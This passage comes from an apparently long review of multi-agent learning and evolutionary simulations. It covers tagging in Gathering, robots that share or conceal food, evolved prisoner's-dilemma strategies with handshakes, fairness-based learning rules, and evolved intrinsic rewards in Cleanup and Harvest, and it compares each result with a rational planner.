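In another run, Perolat and colleagues allowed only one of the twelve agents to tag. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the supply. The others depleted the rest of the map and collected less. When every agent could tag and walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards. Its lead was temporary if the regions were equally productive, but lasted on a map where one region was richer than the others.

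Perolat and colleagues then plotted the average returns of taggers and non-taggers for every mix of the two, in a chart called a Schelling diagram. After 3,000 episodes, taggers had higher returns than non-taggers in every mix, so an agent choosing once between the two policies to maximise its own return would tag. The group as a whole did best when seven agents did not tag, yet each of the seven would have gained by switching. The comparison covers only policies that agents had learned. A policy of harvesting slowly and tagging only those who overharvest might have done better than either.

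The recovery may not be a general result. In three harvesting games with similar rules, Guo and colleagues' individually rewarded agents ended with returns of 67 to 71, while agents that shared a common reward ended with 338 to 420. Their agents used a different learning algorithm, and in the main training runs they all shared one network, which may have made it harder for individuals to specialise in guarding territory. In all nine games of the suite, individual rewards produced lower returns than the common reward.

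Group size may partly explain why twelve agents failed to restrain themselves when a single agent could. Geng and colleagues analysed a game in which contributions to a common pool grow and are then shared equally, and any defection risks degrading the environment for the whole group. With the parameter values they simulated, universal cooperation is stable only in groups of four or fewer. In a larger group, each agent's restraint affects the environment too little to make up for the reward the agent gives up.

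### Did the agents become aggressive?

The agents in these experiments attacked more as training went on, but the evidence suggests that attacking was a means of getting apples rather than aggression for its own sake. Tagging another agent earned no reward in itself, and no agent was copied, so training could favour attacks only for the apples they brought in. Perolat and colleagues' agents also stopped tagging when it gained them nothing and resumed when scarcity made it useful.

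Independent learners do much worse with attacks that benefit them only by changing a partner's behaviour. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, let independent learners fine each other, with the punisher losing as much as the partner it fined. In one of their games, an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. The learners failed to find an effective way of punishing and kept taking each other's coins. A fine benefits the punisher only if it changes what the partner learns to do, and independent learners ignore that effect. Tagging, by contrast, removes a rival for a while, which benefits the tagger even if the rival never changes its behaviour.

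Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality, in which the agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning". This limitation matters when comparing the agents with a rational planner. In the settings that turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas, a one-shot maximiser would choose the aggressive policy, as the learners tended to under scarcity. A far-sighted maximiser that remembered earlier attacks might do better by leaving a peaceful rival alone and retaliating against a hostile one. A maximiser that could commit to a policy could announce that it would fire only on agents that fire first, which would make peace the rival's best reply, but the games gave agents no way to make such a commitment.

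Memory makes far-sighted cooperation possible, but agents may still not learn it. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium and ordinary selfish training does not reliably escape it, so they built the far-sighted behaviour in by hand. Their agent learns one policy that maximises the two players' total reward and another that maximises its own. It follows the cooperative policy until its partner has gained too much by deviating, then switches to the selfish one for long enough to cancel the gain. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, also say that independent learning often ends in mutual defection unless someone changes the rewards. Geng and colleagues' agents escaped defection with unchanged rewards, which limits that claim, though their games were much simpler.

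A planner that controls every agent has no reason to attack in Gathering, where apples return on a timer however many agents are collecting them. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, came close to this case by asking language models to write one program for all ten agents that would maximise their average reward. When the models also received measures of equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. With the average reward as their only feedback, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. The average reward gives no reason for this combat, and the agents did not learn it by playing. It may reflect what the models already associated with games of this kind.

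The learners' attacks might still become a disposition once training stops. A network with fixed weights can't learn that apples have become plentiful, so it may keep attacking. The payoff estimates in Gathering depend on something like this, because Leibo and colleagues treated agents trained under scarcity as defectors in every setting. But the payoffs alone don't show how often those agents fired in a new setting. To find out, an experimenter would need to count their shots there, first with the weights fixed and then with learning switched back on.

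## Evolution of robot controllers, game strategies and learning rules

The agents in Gathering changed their behaviour as they learned, but they did not reproduce. In other experiments, agents can reproduce, but each keeps the same controller or strategy for its whole life, so only selection, mutation and chance can change how the population behaves.

### Robots that shared food

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulates small wheeled robots that forage in groups of eight, pushing food items to a white wall. Each robot is controlled by a neural network with 33 connection weights, each set by one gene. The network also determines whether the robot keeps or shares each item it delivers. A robot gains c units of fitness if it keeps the item, but if it shares, it gains nothing and the other seven robots split b units between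 them. The genes start at random values, and the robots at first share about half of the items they deliver.

Each population had 200 such groups and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its own fitness. Waibel and colleagues set the relatedness r by placing clones in the same group. For example, seven clones and one unrelated robot give an r of 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran 20 populations for each combination.

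Sharing became common wherever r, the robots' relatedness, exceeded c/b and rare wherever r fell below it, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Here c is the fitness a robot gave up by sharing and b is the fitness the others gained. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing even when c was only a hundredth of b, so they got about 1% of what each item would have brought them if everyone had shared.

Where r equalled c/b, selection had no effect on sharing, so these treatments work as a neutral control. The average level of sharing stayed near one half, but individual populations drifted far apart, with more than ten times the variance of the other treatments. A high level of sharing in a single population would therefore have been weak evidence that selection favoured sharing.

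Hamilton's rule held even though many mutations had large effects and the usual derivation assumes small ones. However, the payoffs were additive by design, so a shared item was worth the same no matter how many other robots shared. Waibel and colleagues note that in nature the value of help often depends on what others do.

None of the three maximisers would have shared. A shared item brings the sharer nothing, so a one-shot maximiser keeps it. The robots have no memory of past encounters, so sharing cannot earn later favours, and a far-sighted maximiser keeps the item too. Committing maximisers would all gain, at any relatedness, by promising to share if the others did, but the robots cannot make or observe promises. The evolved robots behaved more like a planner that treats its own choice as evidence about its clones' choices, and so shares whenever rb exceeds c.

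The robots' sensors cannot distinguish a clone from a stranger, so a robot from a highly related population would presumably keep sharing in a group of strangers and get nothing in return. Moving robots between groups would directly test whether selection had produced a disposition.

Other robot experiments found that help depended on relatedness. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots in an arena with small tokens, which one robot can push, and large tokens, which need at least two. Delivering a large token adds one unit of fitness to every robot in the group, while delivering a small one adds one unit only to the robot that pushed it. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, robots learned over the generations to push together when the arena held only large tokens. When it held both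 kinds, unrelated robots pushed small tokens, and related robots pushed large ones even though this lowered their own fitness.

Evolved behaviour can look more hostile than it is. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory foraged in pairs for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often. Robots paired with random partners helped less than they did when the experimenters made the partner invisible, so that any help was accidental. This means they were actively avoiding giving help, but collisions are often harmful to robots, so keeping clear of a partner can also benefit a robot's own foraging.

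Relatedness can arise without shared genes. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots may give up some of their chance of survival to help robots they share information with. Population-based training, which copies trained weights from one agent to another, could unintentionally create this kind of relatedness.

### Robots that concealed food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved 100 groups of ten simulated robots for 500 generations and repeated this 20 times. Each arena contained food and poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost a point for each unit near the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, visible to others, without losing points. The highest-scoring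 fifth of all 1,000 robots became parents, and the program assigned their offspring to new groups at random, so groupmates were unrelated.

The first robots emitted light at random. As later generations got better at finding food, they gathered beside it, and their light inadvertently showed where it was. Robots evolved to approach blue light, so a robot that lit up near the food attracted competitors. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Selection then reduced light near the food. The information the light gave about the food's location peaked in generation 16 and fell steeply until generation 46. In a separate experiment, robots that had to emit light at random became more and more attracted to it.

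Concealment never became complete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that once the light had become less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up near food. Their direct evidence for this is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the strength of selection against emitting it averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 repetitions. Mutation also contributed. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold for the second half of the experiment, the frequency of light near food was 8% instead of 12%.

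National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* described this result as deception. The robots mainly withheld a true signal, though, while "deception" suggests a false one. They were still slightly attracted to blue light at the end, which would make little sense if the light usually led them away from food.

A maximiser that knew the effect of its light would never emit it near the food. Selection moved the population towards that policy but did not fully reach it, because selection acts only weakly against mistakes that barely reduce fitness. The robots that kept signalling departed from rational planning, but their signalling was a leftover error and is not evidence of evolved generosity.

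### Agents evolved without a stated objective

Researchers defined fitness in all these experiments, but a project at Harvard's Kempner Institute gives its agents no reward or score. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), published by the institute, describes grid worlds that support tens of thousands of agents over millions of time steps. The agents must find food and water and avoid hazards to survive, and when one reproduces, its offspring get a mutated copy of its small neural network.

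Such a world still has fitness, since some agents leave more offspring than others, but its rules determine fitness indirectly. For example, *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes an earlier world called NoiseWorld, where two agents reproduce when they come close together and a random agent dies with each birth. Agents that often approach others should therefore leave more offspring, even though nobody set out to select for sociability.

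In the Kempner worlds, agents with better sensors, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to travel long distances between food and water. A planner that wanted to survive and reproduce would do the same. Sensor quality also affected whether agents evolved to fight. The winner of a fight takes everything on the contested square, so fighting may be only a way to get food, as it was in Gathering. An experimenter could test this by making food plentiful and counting attacks.

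Large worlds were more stable than small ones, where useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or the spread of mutations that later proved harmful.

### Axelrod's populations

Researchers can write out a whole strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas it is hard to say exactly what strategy a robot's network follows. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) encodes each strategy as a string of 70 genes. Sixty-four genes specify a move for every possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supply an imaginary history for the start of the game. This allows 2⁷⁰ strings, far too many to test one by one.

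Each run started with 20 random strings and lasted 50 generations. The strategies played games of 151 rounds against eight fixed opponents, which Axelrod had picked because scores against them predicted 98% of the variation in his second computer tournament. Strategies with higher scores had more offspring. Each offspring combined the genes of two parents, with occasional mutations.

Most of the 40 runs produced strategies much like Tit for Tat, the tournament's winner, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. But in 11 runs the typical strategy did substantially better. It defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to identify its opponent. It then exploited one of the eight opponents and returned to cooperation with most of the others. It lost some cooperation with two opponents but gained overall.

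A planner that knew the eight opponents would have chosen a strategy at least as exploitative in every run. The other 29 populations did not find one because a mutant that defects on the first move scores worse unless it already has the genes to make use of the opponent's reply. Axelrod calls the early choices that trapped these populations evolutionary commitments, by which he means a loss of flexibility, not a decision to bind oneself in order to influence a partner. Their reciprocity is therefore a disposition that a planner with the same goal would not have had, but it came from the limits of the search and not from any advantage over exploitation.

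Axelrod doubted that the exploiters would do well elsewhere. If the opponents had also been subject to selection, the one being exploited would have become rarer, and the exploiters' advantage would have shrunk.

He then made the strategies play one another instead of the fixed opponents. At first, few responded to what their partners did, and defecting scores best against an unresponsive partner, so cooperation declined. After 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread, because they did well with each other and defectors could not exploit them for long. Cooperation and average scores then rose. In both periods, selection favoured roughly what a far-sighted player maximising its score would have done against the partners available at the time.

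### Selection for tournament score

*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) repeated the first kind of experiment on a larger scale, with more than 170 opponents. Despite the title, most of its strategies came from an evolutionary algorithm, and none learned from reward between matches. By default, the algorithm ran for 500 generations of 40 candidates each. In each generation, the ten with the best average scores survived, and altered versions of them filled the remaining places.

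They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with matches of 200 rounds, and repeated it 50,000 times. Strategies trained for total score took the first 11 places. The best averaged 2.955 points a round, compared with 3 for unbroken mutual cooperation. The top strategies never defected first, but they retaliated quickly and took advantage of weaker opponents.

High-scoring strategies rarely beat their opponents in individual matches. None of the 11 trained strategies beat more than 60 of its 175 opponents, whereas a strategy that always defects beat about 162. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins. Selecting for wins rather than score would have produced very different agents from the same game.

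The choice of opponents may explain why these strategies did not defect first when Axelrod's best ones did. The tournament's payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Over 200 rounds, cooperating throughout earns 600 points against either an unconditional cooperator or Grudger, a strategy that never cooperates again after a single defection. Always defecting earns 1,000 points against the unconditional cooperator but only 204 against Grudger. Testing an opponent by defecting can therefore gain 400 points or lose 396. A player that maximised its long-run score but could not tell the two types apart would try it only if unconditional cooperators were at least about as common as grudgers. Harper and colleagues likewise suggest that the harsh retaliators in their training pool may explain why training did not produce extortion strategies.

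Because the opponents were fixed, selection only searched for the strategy that scored highest against them. It found something close to what an agent maximising its long-term score with the same information would choose. The evolved strategies cooperate because cooperation scores well against that pool, and a pool of unconditional cooperators would presumably have produced exploiters.

### Selection for taking over a population

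In these tournaments, strategies do not play their own copies. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) used the Moran process, a model of selection in a population of fixed size, so that a strategy's fitness also depended on how well it did against its own copies. With N players, the process works as follows:

1. Every player plays a match against every other player.
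2. One player becomes a parent, with a probability proportional to its total score.
3. A copy of the parent replaces a player chosen at random.
4. The cycle repeats until all players have the same strategy.

The probability that a strategy takes over is called its fixation probability. Suppose that one entrant joins N − 1 residents, and let f_k and g_k be the average scores of entrants and residents when there are k entrants. The entrant's fixation probability is

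1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + g₁g₂/(f₁f₂) + … + g₁g₂…g_{N−1}/(f₁f₂…f_{N−1})).

If both types always score the same, the entrant takes over with probability 1/N. This is the neutral baseline, so an entrant that takes over more often has an advantage. The formula is accurate for strategies without randomness, and Knight and colleagues relied on simulation for the others.

For example, a single Grudger enters a population of three unconditional defectors, with matches of 200 rounds. The Grudger loses slightly to each defector, 199 points to 204. But two Grudgers earn 600 each when they meet, so if the first happens to leave a copy, both do well. The formula gives the Grudger a 35% chance of taking over, compared with 25% for a neutral entrant. Against a single defector, the Grudger has no other Grudger to meet, and its chance is 49%, just below the neutral 50%.

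Knight and colleagues used this process to train three finite state machines, in populations of 12, 10 and 8 players. Each machine chooses its move from an internal state, which changes according to the opponent's move. During training, each candidate strategy started as half of the population, with one of 150 opponents as the other half, and its fitness was its average fixation probability. In fewer than 50 generations, two of the machines, TF1 and TF2, had evolved a way to recognise players using the same strategy.

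TF1 opens with two cooperative moves and a defection. If its opponent does the same, TF1 cooperates from then on, unless the opponent later defects. If the opponent opens differently, TF1 almost always ends up defecting. TF2 similarly opens with one cooperative move and two defections. Knight and colleagues call such an opening a handshake, and nobody programmed it. The players have no labels, so they reveal their type only through their moves.

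The handshake makes a population harder to invade. When TF1 meets a copy of itself, it loses only 2 of a possible 600 points to the one round of mutual defection. A single unconditional cooperator among 13 Grudgers earns the same as they do, so it takes over by chance one time in 14. Among 13 copies of TF1, the cooperator would earn about 6 points a match if TF1 defected after the failed handshake, and it would have almost no chance of taking over. In populations of 14, TF1 kept out a single entrant 99.7% of the time on average, compared with 95.9% for Grudger.

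TF1's handshake hurts it when it is the invader. Against a Grudger, the handshake sets off mutual defection for the rest of the match, so TF1 scores about 208 points instead of the 600 it would have got by simply cooperating. The best invader, a machine trained for tournament score, took over the population from a single copy 21% of the time, three times the neutral rate. The table gives some of the rankings among the study's 164 strategies, with 1 the best.

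| Strategy | Origin | Invading, N = 2 | Invading, N = 14 | Resisting, N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 | Trained for tournament score | 31 | 1 | Below 16 |
| TF1 | Trained for takeover | 7 | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 | Trained for takeover | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 | Trained for takeover, with noise | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Collective Strategy | Designed by hand, with a handshake | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Defector | Always defects | 2 | 101 | 102 |
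| ZD-Extort-4 | An extortion strategy | 16 | 145 | 117 |

The difference between N = 2 and N = 14 fits the earlier prediction that small populations favour aggression. With two players, each meets only its rival, so selection depends entirely on which one scores higher, and unconditional defection ranks second. In larger populations, a strategy also needs to score well against copies of itself, and defectors score badly against each other.

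Knight and colleagues conclude that training for takeover caused the handshakes, since machines trained for score do not appear to have them. But TF3, the third machine trained for takeover, has no handshake either. It had fewer states than the other two and was trained with a smaller population and 1% noise, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Noise is a plausible reason, because a random error can spoil a handshake. Further runs support the main conclusion. When they tried to evolve something like the Collective Strategy, they obtained several similar strategies, including a lookup table that opened with a defection and a cooperation.

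How TF1 compares with a planner depends on the planner's goal. A planner that wanted the highest score in each match would not use TF1's handshake, because many opponents in this pool punish a defection. A planner that wanted its own type to take over the population might well use it. For the second planner, the loss in a match with a Grudger is partly an advantage, because the Grudger's score also falls, from 600 to about 203. TF1 is therefore irrational if judged by its match score, but not obviously irrational if judged by the fitness it was selected for.

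The handshake also resembles the secret handshake in the models of evolving preferences, where entrants cooperate only with each other, and it can be mimicked in the same way. Another strategy that happened to play TF1's opening could obtain its cooperation, and two strategies with similar openings, Fortress3 and Fortress4, do cooperate with TF2. TF1 and TF2 refuse to cooperate with almost every strategy that uses the wrong opening. A committing maximiser might also make its cooperation conditional, but it would have no reason to reject a partner that was willing to cooperate just because it used the wrong opening.

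Harper and colleagues expected that selecting for the margin of victory might produce strategies more like extortion. When Knight and colleagues tried it on strategies that remember a single round, the resulting strategy was nearly the same as Grudger. It cooperated 95% of the time after mutual cooperation and defected after any other outcome.

### Selection among learning rules

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) applies selection to the rules by which agents learn, whereas the strategies discussed so far were fixed during an agent's life. Pairs of agents play a repeated game with strategies that depend only on the previous round. Between games, an agent considers a slight change to its strategy and calculates what each player would earn if it made the change.

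A selfish learner takes its partner's strategy as given, as the naive learners in Gathering did, and switches whenever the new strategy increases its own payoff. The alternative is a rule that McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning. For each decision, an agent with this rule randomly chooses either to increase the sum of the two payoffs or to pursue fairness by reducing the difference between them. It is more likely to choose fairness when the current difference is larger.

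In the main example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of selfish learners with random strategies and let them learn until neither strategy had changed for 10,000 steps. About 6% of the pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was a team learner, the pair usually cooperated.

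A single team learner can do this even if both agents start by always defecting. Their payoffs are then equal but low, so the team learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. This lowers its own payoff at first. If its partner takes advantage, the difference in payoffs grows, and the team learner shifts towards fairness. It tends to arrive at a strategy that cooperates more when its partner does. Cooperation then increases the partner's payoff, so a selfish partner learns to cooperate. Pairs of selfish learners that started from mutual defection never escaped it.

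Total payoff and fairness are both necessary goals. An agent whose only goal was total payoff ended up cooperating unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. An agent whose only goal was fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as well as selfishness alone.

Which rule selection favours depends on how long agents learn before selection acts. McAvoy and colleagues used the payoffs after a given number of learning steps as fitness, so the rule with the higher average payoff spreads. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning wins because the team learner has already lost payoff by cooperating, but its partner has not yet learned to respond. After about 60 steps, team learning does better against both kinds of partner and spreads even if it starts with one agent in a thousand. In between, whichever rule is already common tends to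 win.

This matters for population-based training, where an engineer chooses how much agents learn between rounds of copying. Copying too early could eliminate agents whose approach would have succeeded later. But McAvoy and colleagues' learners search nearby strategies and calculate payoffs exactly, so their figures of 20 and 60 steps do not carry over to neural networks.

The advantage of team learning also depends on the game. Team learning took over in every version of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt that McAvoy and colleagues studied. In Chicken, it took over if mutual cooperation had a higher payoff than taking turns to yield. Selfish learning could persist where taking turns had the higher payoff, because selfish learners then tend to settle on one player yielding every time, which is unfair but can have the highest possible total payoff. Selection in this model responds only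 to the average payoff of each rule, so fairness spread in the other games only because it led to higher payoffs.

These results are consistent with the prediction that payoff maximisers survive when preferences are hidden. The learners cannot see each other's goals, but each can work out how its partner's current strategy would respond to a change in its own. A team learner's fairness therefore influences its partner through the learner's strategy, much as a visible preference would.

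A maximiser of long-run payoff that had to choose between selfish and team learning in advance would also choose team learning. If it could choose freely, it might do better. Against a selfish learner that had come to cooperate every time, it could cooperate in just over half the rounds and leave its partner with slightly more than nothing. It would then earn almost 1.5 a round, compared with the team learner's 1. McAvoy and colleagues tested the spread of team learning only against selfish learning, so the result does not show that team learning would survive competition from a rule designed to get the larger share.

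An agent with the team-learning rule can also act against its own interest. Against a fixed extortion strategy, full cooperation brings the highest payoff, so a far-sighted maximiser would accept the unequal split. In simulations, a team learner did not reach full cooperation, because that would have increased the inequality. McAvoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an earlier experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Full cooperation earned the most against both a generous program and an extortionate one. Cooperation started at about 31% and rose to 85% against the generous program, but only to 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer.

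## Populations that evolve their own reward functions

McAvoy and colleagues wrote the learning rules themselves and let selection choose between them. Selection can also shape what an agent learns to pursue, if part of the agent's reward comes from a small neural network whose weights mutate and spread through a population. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built such a population at DeepMind and tested it in two games where selfish behaviour is rewarded immediately but harms the group later. Whether the agents came to cooperate depended on which agents played together and whose scores counted as fitness.

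### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games put five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. An agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the apples' growth, and past a critical level no apples grow. Every episode starts past that level, so no agent can collect apples until one cleans the water. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the field. An agent does best by waiting near the apples while others clean, but if all five agents wait, none of them gets anything.

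Harvest resembles Perolat and colleagues' common-resource game, in which overharvesting destroys the supply of apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used both Cleanup and Harvest before Wang and colleagues did, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In their version of Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows in a given step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Harvest's beam fines its target instead of removing it, so the attacker gains no apples directly by firing it.

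### A reward function that can mutate

In Wang and colleagues' design, an agent's total reward at each step is

r + v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂).

Here r is the reward from the environment, and the rest of the formula is an intrinsic reward computed by a network with two hidden units. The list f holds the recent environmental rewards of all five players, starting with the agent's own. The weights v and w and the offsets b, 14 numbers in all, evolve. For example, if v₁ and w₁ are positive and v₂ is zero, the agent gets extra reward when the players around it are collecting apples.

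Recent income is a running total that shrinks by 2.5% per step before the program adds the new reward, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. Without this smoothing, the network would respond to whoever picked an apple at that moment. Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the network read each player's forecast of its own future reward. That version did worse and was less stable, probably because the forecasts are of little use until the agents learn to forecast well.

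The population has 50 agents, each with its own policy network, and the program runs 500 games in parallel. Learning is the fast loop, in which gradient descent adjusts an agent's policy after each stretch of play to increase its total reward, including the intrinsic part.

Selection is the slow loop and uses population-based training. An agent's fitness is a moving average of its returns, which count only apples and fines, not intrinsic reward. If a mutation rewarded an agent for standing still, the agent would learn to stand still, and its low returns would then lead to its removal from the population. After each change, the program waits at least four million steps before comparing the agent with others again, so that the agent has time to learn from a new reward function.

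Wang and colleagues arranged the reward networks in two ways. In the individual arrangement, each agent has its own reward network, which spreads if the agent earns more than others. In the shared arrangement, reward networks form a separate population. The program draws one for each game and gives it to all five players, who keep their own policies. Policies still compete on individual income, but a reward network's fitness is the combined income of the five players who used it.

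They also grouped players either at random or by assortative matching, which ranks agents by how cooperative they were in their last game and puts those of similar rank together. They measured cooperation in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far its return fell below the group's average.

### What each arrangement produced

The table gives the combined reward of the five players at the end of training, for reward networks that read past income.

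| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | High | High |
| Shared by all five players | Random | High | High |

The 400 in Harvest is what the group gets if everyone collects as fast as possible and ruins the supply.

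An example with invented numbers shows why individual reward networks fail under random matching. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up 60 apples and lets each of the other four agents collect 40 more. If its reward network values their income at half its own, cleaning changes its total reward by 0.5 × 160 − 60 = +20, so it learns to clean. But its fitness falls by 60 while the others' fitness rises, so selection removes its reward network. With a shared network, cleaning raises the group's income by 160 − 60 = 100, and that gain counts toward the fitness of the network that caused it. In terms of Hamilton's rule, sharing raises the assortment among reward networks to 1.

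It is more surprising that assortative matching had no effect without a reward network. An agent that cleans in one game plays with other cleaners in the next, so a far-sighted maximiser that knew the matching rule might well clean for its own benefit. The learners could not take this into account because they discounted rewards at 0.99 per step, which halves the weight of a reward after 69 steps, and the benefit of a better group came only after the current game ended. Selection also copied the policies of agents with high rewards, but learning from individual reward presumably eroded any habit of cleaning faster than copying could spread it. The evolved reward made cleaning worthwhile within the game. Under assortative matching, the agents' cooperation is therefore close to what a selfish but far-sighted planner might choose, and they needed an altered reward to find it because their learning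 was short-sighted.

The score of zero in Cleanup reflects poor learning as well as selfishness. When nobody else cleans, an agent that waits earns nothing, so even a selfish planner would consider cleaning until some apples grew and then collecting them before the other four agents took them all. A learner has to discover that whole sequence by trial and error, with no reward until the end.

### Hand-designed guilt and envy

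Hughes and colleagues had already obtained cooperation in both games with an intrinsic reward that they designed themselves. They took it from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike inequality in either direction. With e for recent income, as before, and N players, agent i's reward at each step is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

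where the sums run over the other players j. The α term penalises earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The β term penalises earning more, which they call guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one player has a recent income of 10 and the other four have 5 each, guilt at this strength costs the leader 0.25 per step, and envy costs each of the others 6.25.

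In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a large return, with two agents consistently cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this gives the others more to collect. Envy did not help, since fining an idle agent does not make cleaning itself more attractive.

In Harvest, envy helped a lot and guilt only a little. A single envious agent among five was enough to make the apples last, because it fined agents that overharvested. However, the fines used up a large part of what the group collected.

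When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, it no longer helped in either game. The penalty has to arrive while an agent is overharvesting or neglecting to clean, because the agent would otherwise notice the damage much later or never connect it with its own behaviour. The agents' apparent concern for others is therefore partly a way of speeding up learning.

The built-in preferences also made agents give up income even when they could not benefit later. In one small test game, an agent has all the apples and can press a button to send its uneaten ones to another agent in a separate room. A planner that maximizes its own income would never press the button, and the selfish learners behaved as predicted. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing by doing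 so.

Hughes and colleagues left open whether selection alone could produce inequity aversion. Agents with Wang and colleagues' shared networks earned about as much as agents with the hand-designed reward, but the evolved networks did not simply reproduce guilt and envy.

In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₂, ended near zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that a simple reward, in which other players' income is rewarding in itself, was enough. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs. The researchers suggest that the agents there needed a more complex reward to keep others from overharvesting.

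The first-layer weights w tended to be positive, so each hidden unit adds up the players' incomes and cannot compare one player's with another's, as guilt and envy require. Two sums with opposite signs and different offsets can produce a reward that rises with the group's income up to a point and then levels off or falls, which would discourage fast harvesting by anyone. Shared networks that read past income led to very equal incomes in Harvest, with less fining than individual networks or those that read forecasts. If this reading of the weights is right, that equality was a by-product of restraint and not something the reward measured.

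### Whether the designers put the cooperation in

A sceptic could object that the experimenters built in the cooperation themselves. They scored the shared reward networks by group income, so networks that raised group income would be expected to spread. Under assortative matching, the program measured each agent's cooperation and matched cooperative agents with each other. The arrangement most like ordinary competition, with individual networks and random partners, produced little cooperation.

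The objection is largely correct against anyone who cites the study as evidence that competition produces altruism. Wang and colleagues do not claim this. They say that evolutionary theory predicts the failure under random matching, and they introduced the other arrangements to overcome it.

The designers chose what selection would measure, but selection determined the reward networks' weights, which differed between the two games. A good fitness measure for the reward networks did not guarantee good behaviour, because the policies still competed on individual income. A policy that let others clean could have earned more than its partners and spread. The group's income stayed high anyway, probably because the shared reward kept training every policy towards cleaning, including newly copied ones.

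Unlike the individual arrangement, the shared one gives all five players the same reward network and uses group income as fitness, so the comparison doesn't fully show which change caused the success. With the invented numbers above, either would have been enough. Scoring a lone cleaner's own network by group income would credit it with +100. If all five players carry the same network, the average income of its carriers is the group's income divided by five, so scoring by individual income would favour the same networks. Testing each change separately would show whether both work in practice. The study also had no neutral control for the shared reward networks. Such a control would show how much selection contributed, which is uncertain because the networks started out varied and any positive reward for others' income might help in Cleanup.

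Assortative matching in Harvest counts an agent as cooperative if it earned less than its group, so it cannot distinguish an agent that held back from one that is bad at finding apples or has just paid several fines. The program also ranked agents by their actual earnings, whereas agents outside such an experiment might be able to fake cooperation, as the mimics do in the models of evolving preferences.

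Every reward network also needs to know what the other players have earned. Wang and colleagues concede that they assumed perfect knowledge of this and suggest adding noise or deception. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that agents in realistic settings may lack this information. Their own agents estimate how much each partner's latest action helped them, compared with the action they expected, and give helpful partners a share of their reward. This is also meant to protect the agents from exploitation, a weakness that Hughes and colleagues acknowledge in their guilty agents. But Kong and colleagues designed the rule by hand, so their work does not show that selection would find it.

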